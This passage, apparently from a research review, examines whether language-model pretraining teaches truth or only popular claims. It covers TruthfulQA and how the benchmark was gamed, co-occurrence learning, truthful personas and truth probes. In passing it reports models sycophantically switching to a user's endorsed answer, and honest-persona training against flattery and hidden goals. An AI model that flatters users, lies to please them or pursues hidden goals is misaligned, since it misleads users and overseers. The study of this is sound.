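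Some of this comes from how Lin and colleagues built and scored the test. They counted "No comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful, which favours small models that say very little. They also produced 437 of the questions by discarding ones that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58 per cent figure doesn't measure how often GPT-3 was wrong in general. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers don't help, and the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend although the questions had not been filtered against them. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the misconceptions were evidently the problem. Lin and colleagues had designed the questions so that "correct answers are not incentivized by the standard LM objective", and they found the poor results unsurprising.

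The trend has since reversed. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, from January 2025, the benchmark's creators reported that the most capable models often scored highest and that the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Scores seemed to improve with size even among base models, though the creators were unsure whether this held for open-ended answers. Base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, a difference they attributed to post-training.

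TruthfulQA scores have become hard to interpret, though. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Nearly all models did better on this version than on the original, which suggests that they hadn't been exploiting the flaw.

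The new version also has a flaw. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, again without the questions. It picked out true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Negations helped most, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the same features are almost useless.

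Open-ended scores are hard to compare over time because the model that Lin and colleagues trained as an automatic judge is now deprecated, according to *HalluLens* (2025). *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a post-trained model scored 61.1 per cent on all 817 questions by a measure called "Both", presumably the share of answers that were both true and informative. On that measure, GPT-3 scored 21 per cent and the human participant 87. In the 2026 study, training on TruthfulQA's own data raised scores by 7.5 points, while training on other data raised them by 1.0. The questions have been public for five years, and recent web corpora very likely contain many of them with the answers.

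### Learning which words go together

TruthfulQA measures what models output but does not show how they learned it. Models may learn only which words appear together. For example, a model may name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often occur in the same text.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this with invented facts, which could not have been in any model's training data. They wrote 20 pairs of facts, such as "the capital city of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton is famous for its lion", and fine-tuned existing models on one of two texts. The "narrative" text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. The "referencing" text stated the facts indirectly. For example, it might colour Copperton green and two other cities red and blue, then add that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. Andoria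 appears as often with each wrong city as with the right one, so a model can't identify the capital from how often the names appear together.

The researchers then compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". For models trained on the narrative text, the two probabilities were nearly the same. These models had learned to associate the names, largely regardless of the "not". The table gives the accuracy of two of the models on several kinds of question.

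| Question | Llama 3 8B, narrative (%) | Llama 3 8B, referencing (%) | Gemma 7B, narrative (%) | Gemma 7B, referencing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
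| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Models trained on narrative text could recite facts but often failed to use them. To find out which layers held the new knowledge, Zhang and colleagues undid the training one layer at a time. Reciting facts learned from the narrative text depended on the models' middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. They suggest that a model learns co-occurrence first because it is easier, and that once this has minimized the loss, nothing drives further learning. In line with this, when they reset the upper two-thirds of Llama 3 8B and trained it again on the same narrative text, its accuracy on the two-step question about Andoria's capital rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent.

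A model that learned about compound X this way could repeat the sales claim without connecting it to anything else, such as a description of people who took the compound and forgot as many words as everyone else. The trial reports might even strengthen the link between "compound X" and "memory", because they also mention both.

This result carries over only partly to pretraining, where a common fact appears in far more than ten wordings. Zhang and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and the gap was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B scored 61.3 per cent on multi-step questions after training on ordinary text and 74.6 per cent after training on referencing text. The term "factual association" is also misleading here, because it means knowledge that a model can reason with. Every statement in the training text was true in its invented world, and a colour puzzle built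 around a falsehood would presumably have taught the model that falsehood just as thoroughly.

Later work suggests that co-occurrence is only part of what models learn. *Facts in Stats* (2025) argues that plain prediction probably teaches models to recall facts because the same facts recur in varied contexts, in effect as paraphrases. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech to children, with separate tokens for a thing in the surroundings and the word that names it. The models first relied on how often the two tokens occurred together, but their later improvement did not follow those counts. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that this isn't contact with the world, because the surroundings reached the models as tokens.

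Simple word counts from the training data explain some behaviour in pretrained models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared two small OLMo 2 models with counts of word sequences and co-occurrences in the models' training data. When choosing a verb tense to go with a year, the models matched those counts more closely than random baselines did.

The most direct follow-up, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), tests facts that models learned in pretraining. Mehri and Schütze took relations such as the one between places and their continents, and replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the places (Paris goes with crab) without explaining the rule, then checked whether the models gave the right animal for others,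 such as Munich. A model can do this only by using what it learned in pretraining about where Munich is.

The results varied greatly from one relation to another. They tended to be better when a simple probe could more accurately read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations for the place name before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how often the names appeared in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. Pretraining on ordinary text evidently gives models some knowledge they can build on and some they can only recite. That is more than the co-occurrence account allows, although neither Mehri and Schütze nor Zhang and colleagues compared true beliefs with false ones.

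### What would count against the view

The frequency calculation shows that the loss doesn't reward truth as such, but truth can still be useful for prediction. People who write out a multiplication usually get it right, so a model that can multiply will predict their answers better. Whether compound X works also affects many other sentences in the corpus. If it does nothing, later trials will mostly find no difference, and reviews will list it as ineffective. A model that has learned this may predict those passages better.

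The calculation also covers only a model's outputs. A model that had learned the truth about compound X would still minimise its loss by predicting "does" with probability 0.9 when it had no clue to the source, because the page would probably continue that way. We therefore can't tell from its answer in that context whether it has learned anything more than the sales pitch.

A better test would check whether the model uses the truth elsewhere. Researchers could plant invented claims in a pretraining corpus, with the false version nine times as common as the true one, and include other documents whose content depends on the true version. If the trained model reasoned from the true version about new cases, that would be strong evidence against the view. It would also count against the view if a probe on a base model's activations separated true statements from popular falsehoods on subjects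 outside the probe's training data. Correct answers from a finished assistant are much weaker evidence, because post-training may have supplied them.

The rise in base models' TruthfulQA scores is evidence against the view, which implies that scores should fall. It isn't decisive, since newer corpora probably contain the questions and more pages debunking the myths, and developers now mix instructions into the later part of pretraining. A cleaner test would be to train base models of several sizes on the same corpus and ask them open-ended questions about misconceptions that appear in it more often than their corrections do. If the larger models gave more true answers, fitting the text more closely would have made them more truthful, and the view would need at least a serious revision.

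## The view that models can infer truth from unlabelled text

A model that predicts "does" nine times in ten treats every page about compound X as if it came from the same source. A better predictor would use the rest of the page to infer who wrote it. On the more optimistic view of pretraining, such a model also learns which writers tend to be right, and can then favour the truth even when most of the corpus repeats a falsehood.

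### What a clue to the source is worth

Take the same 900 sales pages and 100 trial reports. With no other information, the odds that a page is a trial report are 1 to 9. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the reports, but only 2 per cent of the sales pages, use words such as "placebo" and "randomised" before they reach their verdict. That makes the words 30 times likelier in a report, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

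P(report | words) / P(sales page | words) = (1/9) × 30 = 3.33

The probability of a report is then 3.33/4.33, or 0.77, and the probability of "does" falls to 0.23. On pages without such words, the probability of "does" rises slightly, to 0.96. Averaged over all 1,000 pages, the loss at the verdict drops from 0.47 bits to 0.30, so training favours a model that uses the clue, even though no page is labelled.

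Advertisers can weaken the clue by copying it, and they have good reason to, since the same words reassure customers. If 30 per cent of sales pages come to mention placebos and randomisation, the ratio falls from 30 to 2. The odds that the text is a report are then only 2 to 9, the probability of "does" returns to 0.82, and the average loss rises back to 0.44 bits.

All this applies when the model is continuing a page. A user who asks whether compound X works supplies no trial vocabulary, so a base model could know a great deal about the two kinds of page and still answer that the compound works. Information about sources helps that user only if it affects the answer when no source is given.

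### Models of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the general argument. Bender and Koller had objected that a corpus contains expressions without the intents behind them. Andreas accepts that the intents are missing but points out that most individual documents are coherent, because someone with particular beliefs and goals wrote them. A model that estimates those beliefs from the first half of a document can predict the second half better. Andreas claims that current models sometimes form rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

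Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy experiment on an imaginary encyclopedia, in which each article lists ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent were consistent with an A author, 33 per cent with a B author, and 36 per cent only with an author who believes both sets. A probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A articles, 89 per cent of the propositions it generated came from A.

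Real text can produce similar results. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. After training, a single unit predicted whether a review was favourable with 92 per cent accuracy, and setting its value by hand made the network generate positive or negative reviews.

Neither experiment involves truth, however. The A authors in the encyclopedia are no more right than the B authors, so sorting their articles perfectly gives a network no basis for favouring either group. Andreas's evidence on truthfulness comes from TruthfulQA. GPT-3 answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", about 38 per cent with an ordinary prompt, and fewer than 20 per cent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained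 the facts needed for the answers, so GPT-3 must already have had some of the right answers available and produced them more often when the supposed speaker was someone who would give them.

### The persona hypothesis

Researchers often call such a speaker a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, use the word more broadly, for what a group of writers shares.

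They count text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the subject accept, and as untruthful if it contains plausible errors that people have published. This excludes errors that originate with a model. Their example is COVID-19 vaccines, which the US health agency CDC describes as safe and the conspiracy site InfoWars links to cancer. No source is right about everything, so to learn truthfulness in general, a model has to connect sources that are right about different subjects. It could connect them through shared features, such as a formal tone or agreement on certain facts.

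Joshi and colleagues express this as a two-step process. A persona λ generates writers θ, and each writer generates text x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), x ~ p(x | θ)

A model in training receives only unlabelled text. The hypothesis is that it still infers from the context whether the writer belongs to a truthful or an untruthful group, represents this in its activations, and continues the text accordingly. Under this hypothesis, the model can do so only if truthful writers have features in common.

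Suppose the corpus contains plenty of careful and careless writing about diets and vaccines, but nearly everything about compound X comes from vendors. If the hypothesis is right, the model could still learn to doubt the vendors' claim, because their pages resemble pages that are wrong about diets.

According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues later extended this idea beyond truthfulness to the behaviour of finished assistants. Under this model, an assistant's behaviour comes from a persona that post-training selects and refines from those learned in pretraining.

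### Predicting the truth of an answer from the question

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model infers a persona before it answers. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model with some post-training, and used an automatic judge to mark its answers as truthful or not. They then trained probes to predict the judge's verdict from Alpaca's activations on the question alone. Unlike truth probes trained on statements, these probes predict whether an answer will be truthful before Alpaca has written it.

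The best probe, at the seventeenth layer, reached an F1 score of about 65 per cent, averaged over 20 random splits of the questions. Probes did no better than guessing on the instruction that preceded every question, and they improved as the model was given more of the question. Probing at the end of the answer gave only slightly better results, so most of the information was already in the question. The probe still beat guessing within five of the six largest categories, so it was not just detecting topics on which Alpaca is weak. It did much better on economics than on stereotypes, however.

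Since the activations contain nothing about the answer, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" invites a different answer from "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" That would fit the persona hypothesis, but the probe could also work if the model had no representation of truthful writers. Alpaca will probably get a question wrong if it touches on a popular myth, and a probe could learn to recognise such questions.

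### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

A stronger test is whether changing a model's truthfulness on some subjects also changes it on others. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions, with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions have little factual connection to one another. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for instance, doesn't help a model distinguish weather from climate. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, two question-answering datasets that aren't built around common misconceptions.

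The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. The last column covers 83 questions about misconceptions from BigBench, a different collection, after the researchers removed any that resembled those in TruthfulQA.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge (%) | TruthfulQA, human judges (%) | BigBench, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
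| False answers from TruthfulQA | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Fine-tuning changed truthfulness on TruthfulQA greatly in both directions, and training on ordinary question answering did not have this effect. Truthfulness also improved in categories that the researchers left out of the fine-tuning, such as health, law and other specialised subjects. Fine-tuning on about a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths. Without fine-tuning, twenty examples in the prompt raised truthfulness substantially, but ten did not. Joshi and colleagues argue that so little data is unlikely to teach truthfulness from scratch, and more likely switches the model to a truthful persona it already has.

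In the BigBench column, true answers raised the score by only five points, and each figure has a margin of error of more than ten points, so there may have been no improvement. Only the harm from false answers clearly carried over to BigBench.

Namjoo and colleagues found that true answers in TruthfulQA tend to contain more negations than false ones. A model could therefore learn from a hundred examples to deny whatever the question suggests, which would help it in every category of the benchmark. Training on false answers could teach it to agree instead. Joshi and colleagues added the BigBench test because they knew of this problem, which makes the small gain there more informative. That small gain also fits the 2026 study of truthfulness methods, in which training on other data helped much less than training on TruthfulQA's own.

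*Split Personality Training* (2026) also reports transfer between topics. In two post-trained models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, "honest personas" trained on some kinds of misbehaviour generalised well to other kinds. The topics include flattering the user and pursuing hidden goals, in which a model knowingly acts against the user. According to the paper, a model may also fabricate something without representing it as false. An honest persona would not help a model that has simply learned the sales claim.

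### An arithmetic world with and without truthful writers

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a truthful persona depends on the structure of the corpus by building small corpora whose structure they controlled. The texts are equations, each beginning with a token that names its writer. Every operator has two interpretations, and the researchers arbitrarily chose one as true. If the true meaning of an operator is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful writer gives 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, and an untruthful writer gives 1. No writer is perfectly consistent, but one who is truthful about an operator uses its true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and one who is untruthful uses it at most 20 per cent of the time.

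In one experiment, researchers trained a four-layer model on each of two corpora. In the first corpus, two of the four writers were truthful about every operator and the other two about none. In the second, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers then trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether a model's next answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better on the model trained on the first corpus, which had a consistently truthful group of writers. On the second, their scores varied widely from run to run.

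Another experiment tested what the model would predict when a writer used an operator that writer had not used before. In the text given to the model, writers A, B and C used all four operators, while writer G used only the first three, always truthfully. The table shows which meaning each writer mostly used.

| Operator | With a truthful group: A, B, C | Without a truthful group: A, B, C | G in both corpora |
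|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, true, false | true, false, false | true |
| 2 | true, true, false | true, false, true | true |
| 3 | true, true, false | false, true, false | true |
| 4 | true, true, false | false, true, true | not shown |

When the corpus included a truthful group, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator. It predicted the false meaning for D, another new writer, who had been untruthful about the first three. Without a truthful group, it tended to predict the false meaning for G. The writer most similar to G was A, who agreed with G about the first two operators but was wrong about the fourth. The model had seen the true meaning of the fourth operator many times, because B and C both used it, but nothing connected that meaning with G's other true answers.

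This is good evidence that the structure of a corpus can determine whether truthfulness generalises, at least in very small models. But the arithmetic world differs from the web because every equation carries a label naming its writer. A web page about compound X generally has no such label in the training text, so the model would have to infer who the writer is as well as how reliable they are. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also assumed that true answers are no easier to compute than false ones, and that truthful writers agree about nearly everything. They don't know which features Alpaca's truthful persona rests on, and those features might be spurious, so they don't claim that Alpaca has robustly learned what truth is.

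### Falsehoods that keep company

A model may not need stylistic clues if false statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. A page that says the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to also say the Earth is flat, so a model that has registered the first falsehood can better predict the second.

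Their smallest version has training examples of just two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise random values replace both. A model that knows the facts can use the first one to tell which kind of example it has. When there are very many possible values, this reduces the loss on the second fact by:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ · log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) · log₂(1 − ρ)

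The saving is a full bit when half the examples are false and only 0.08 bits when one in a hundred is. The smaller saving was still enough for a one-layer model trained with ρ = 0.99 to learn the difference between true and false examples. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at first it predicted the correct second fact even after a false first one. Its activations separated the two kinds of example only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, it learned to put less probability on the correct second fact when the first was false.

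Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaves similarly. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a statement about which language someone speaks, the model assigned the correct language a probability 4.55 times lower than after true sentences. A model that detects falsehood this way is better at predicting unreliable documents, which includes continuing them with more falsehoods.

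In the toy model, the true value for a subject is whichever one appears with it most often in training. By that standard, it is true that compound X improves memory, and the trial reports are the exception. Co-occurrence could correct this only through other subjects on which the majority is right. If the vendors' pages also claim that magnets cure cancer, which most of the corpus rejects, a model could learn that these writers are often wrong and discount what they say about memory. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this. Their natural-language experiments trained each small model on a single kind of fact, and they leave transfer between kinds of fact for later work.

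Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weaker than it looks. They used articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was factual. Of the events labelled as certain, about 2.1 per cent were "certain-false", and pairs of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance predicts. But in *MAVEN-FACT*, the source of these labels, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge from the text alone. An event is "certain-false" when the article indicates that it did not happen, as in "the talks never took place". The clustering shows that some articles report more non-events than others, but it is very weak evidence on whether mistaken claims cluster.

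### Whether style tracks reliability

Better evidence on real text comes from American politics. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023) distinguish "belief-speaking", which expresses what the speaker thinks and feels without regard to accuracy, from "fact-speaking", which refers to evidence and the search for accurate information. They asked whether politicians' use of each is related to the quality of the sources they share.

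They measured each style with a list of 37 keywords, chosen partly from 51 people's ratings, and scored texts by how close their words were in meaning to those on each list. The scores agreed reasonably well with human readers' judgments, reaching 0.82 for belief-speaking and 0.77 for fact-speaking on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the *New York Times*, opinion articles scored highest for belief-speaking and science articles for fact-speaking.

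Lasser and colleagues then analysed about four million tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2011 and 2022. They measured the quality of the sources with ratings from NewsGuard, which scores news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether they repeatedly publish false information. Fact-speaking was associated with better sources in both parties. Belief-speaking was associated with worse sources among Republicans, but had no significant relationship with source quality among Democrats in the main analysis.

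The size of the effect is less clear. Lasser and colleagues state that a 10 per cent increase in belief-speaking predicts a drop of 12.8 NewsGuard points for Republicans, but their regression coefficient is −0.128, for a source score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Taken at face value, that coefficient means a drop of 12.8 points for a whole unit of the style score, and about 1.3 points for a tenth of a unit. A whole unit is a very large change, since each party's average moved by only about 0.05 in a decade. Unless the 10 per cent refers to something else, the relationship in tweets is real but small. By comparison, the politician's party was associated with a difference of about seven points.

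The pattern was stronger in the text of the linked articles, which resemble pretraining documents more than tweets do. Across 261,765 articles, belief-speaking predicted a less reliable site, with a coefficient of about −0.6 for articles that Republicans shared and −0.065 for those that Democrats shared. When the researchers repeated the tweet analysis with a separate list of reliability ratings, the results were consistent, and the effect was now significant for Democrats too.

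So the premise of the persona hypothesis holds to some extent, at least for this group of writers. A model could learn a weak connection between evidential language and reliable sources, and that the connection is stronger among some groups of writers than others. However, the study is correlational, and it rates the sites that politicians link to without checking the content of individual tweets or articles. Other stylistic clues may be worthless. The quality filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt favoured text resembling books and Wikipedia, but it gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

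### What a kind of writer would say

The main objection to the optimistic view is that even if the clues are good and a model learns them perfectly, it has only learned to predict what different writers will say. It can predict that a pharmacologist will write "does not" about compound X and a vendor will write "does", but the model as a whole need not hold any belief about the compound. Andreas makes this point about models whose training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, where "these beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". A truthful persona would also reproduce errors that careful writers share, so in 1940 it would have given the human chromosome number as 48 instead of 46.

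Defenders of the view can reply that reliable writers share more than a style. They agree with one another because they are describing the same world, whereas there are many ways to be wrong. If agreement makes text easier to predict, training itself might favour the truth.

Frequency explains part of this. Suppose 100 trial reports say that compound X has no effect, and 900 sales pages each claim one of fifteen benefits, with 60 pages for each benefit. "No effect" is then the most common answer, though only a tenth of the pages give it. A model that just reproduces these frequencies will answer correctly whenever the software picks the most probable continuation.

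The more interesting possibility is that training favours the correct answer beyond its frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

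share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only matches frequencies therefore scores 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take.

Training seems to favour the truth slightly when errors are random. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was 59.0 per cent, though smaller models showed no preference for it on this corpus. With four different errors for every correct solution, the share would be 20 per cent if the model only matched frequencies, but the 86-million-parameter model gave 36.1 per cent. In a related experiment with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the correct solution's share was between 54 and 57 per cent in larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

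The models' preference for correct solutions disappeared when the false solutions all followed a single rule. They preferred the correct solution in 43.5 to 48.8 per cent of comparisons, or about 49 per cent once Krestnikov allowed for the shorter wording of the false solutions. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters stayed within a percentage point of 50. The preference then depended on how often each rule appeared. When the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of comparisons, and this rose to 90 per cent when the rule supplied 80 per cent. Models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which names were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". They did favour correct solutions over one false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov has no explanation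 for this.

The work has a single author, who has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version after better controls undermined them, and mathematical problems differ greatly from web text. But the main contrast appeared in two mathematical corpora and two model designs, and it poses a problem for the optimistic view. Advertising is organised to keep its claims consistent, whereas honest mistakes may vary. The manufacturer of compound X gives every shop the same claim about its benefit, and the shops repeat it in their own words. Conspiracy theories and party slogans are consistent for similar reasons.

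A model might still detect a consistent falsehood if the writers who repeat it are also wrong about other subjects, like the vendors who also sell magnets. Krestnikov's corpora could not test this, because their wrong solutions did not come from writers whom a model could recognise in other text. Joshi and colleagues' equations did have writers, but they were named. A fairer test would leave the writers unnamed, have most of them repeat one falsehood about compound X, and make those same writers wrong about other things on which the rest of the corpus is correct.

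## Whether models separate what is true from what sounds true

The two views of pretraining lead to different predictions about popular falsehoods. If a model learns only what people tend to write, its activations should represent a falsehood such as "compound X improves memory" much as they represent any familiar fact, and longer training should make the model fit the falsehood more closely. If it also learns which writers are reliable, its activations should carry a signal that separates true claims from false ones across many subjects, and its answers should depend more on that signal as training continues.

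Most questions can't test whether a model separates what is true from what sounds true, because the true answer is usually also the popular one. Researchers have used probes to look for a signal that distinguishes the two. More recently, they have tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, on true claims that sound false and false claims that sound true.

### How a truth probe works

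Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build their probes in the usual way. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and they keep 478 aside for testing. The model processes each statement, and the researchers record its activations at the final full stop, where it has taken in the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h, at each of 32 layers. The researchers subtract the average list, μ, and fit a list of weights, w, so that the following estimate agrees as closely as possible with the labels of the other 1,116 statements:

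P(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · (h − μ) multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by its weight and adds up the results. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the estimate. They usually report the probe's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

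A high AUC on the test statements means that a simple formula can recover the labels from the activations. The formula is too simple to supply the knowledge itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a control experiment in which probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and the same probes scored 1.0 on the pretrained model.

But a high AUC doesn't show that the probe detects truth. "Paris is in France" is true, but people also write it often, it joins two names that frequently appear together, and the model would predict it. A probe that detected any of these properties would do well on the city statements. The probe that Joshi and colleagues trained to predict Alpaca's truthfulness from the question alone is similarly ambiguous. A high AUC also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects when it answers.

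### The dispute over truth directions

In 2022, Burns and colleagues separated true statements from false ones without labels. They looked for a direction that gave a statement and its negation opposite values, since only one of the two can be true. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark presented evidence that the separation is linear, meaning that a weighted sum is enough to make it. According to a summary by Poulis and colleagues, the directions Marks and Tegmark found carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

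However, consistency is a weak test of truth. A customer who trusts the vendor also gives opposite answers to "compound X improves memory" and "compound X does not improve memory". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites Farquhar and colleagues (2023) on ambiguities in unsupervised methods like this one, and calls it a long-standing point that an accurate probe may not detect the property it is named for.

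Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that Azaria and Mitchell's well-known probes, which were trained on labeled statements, failed on negated versions of those statements.

Poulis and colleagues examined this failure layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on plain city statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements. They classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true, as false. A probe would make this error if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of association in models fine-tuned on plain statements.

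In the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of sentence correctly. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not" with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and the stable one dominated after that. The model therefore computes something beyond word association, at least for sentences about cities. Earlier studies may disagree partly because they probed different layers.

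### Transfer between subjects

If a model has a general truth signal, a probe trained on one subject should also work on others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. Poulis and colleagues found transfer across an even wider gap, from one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" to statements about cities, which the probe ranked with an average AUC of 0.96.

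These results count against the idea that a model stores only separate facts, but they don't establish that the shared signal is truth. One of Ying and colleagues' "true" statements is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which describes a fictional event. A probe that labels both this and a statement of water's boiling point as true could be detecting agreement with what people write on each subject. That could also explain why it labels correct sums as true, since writers usually get sums right.

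The probes also failed in two situations. In one, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a made-up user had claimed a doctorate and endorsed a different answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could barely detect when the model switched to the user's answer, with an AUC of about 0.55. The probes did better on base models, reaching 0.74 in two sizes of Llama, so post-training seems to have made models represent this sort of lying less like ordinary falsehood.

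In the other situation, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies, because the user had asked for false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked what the user expects should score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which fits neither pattern.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as the specialised ones. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. That conclusion is reasonable, but a direction that fits many datasets is not necessarily a concept the model uses.

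Their view helps explain an apparently contrary finding. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth directions from different tasks mostly have a cosine similarity below 0.5, and presents this as evidence against a universal signal. But a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that ignores directions in which the activations hardly vary explained 98 per cent.

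Probes also transfer less well to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country, then tested it on lists of five. Its AUC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Judging whether compound X works means weighing several trials, which is surely harder than counting cities, so a probe trained on simple facts may be a poor guide to what the model has learned about the compound.

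### Wording and likelihood

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the signal persists when the style changes. They added typos to true and false statements, reordered the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the model's average loss on the text. In a model whose training data is public, perplexity closely followed how often the same word sequences appeared in the corpus.

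On simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. They did worse as the wording became more unusual, and the same decline appeared in every model family tested. The researchers had retrained the probes on the altered text, so the decline was not just a result of a probe having learned one style. Some decline is expected, because typos and machine translation can damage a sentence's content. Still, the truth signal evidently depends a good deal on familiar wording.

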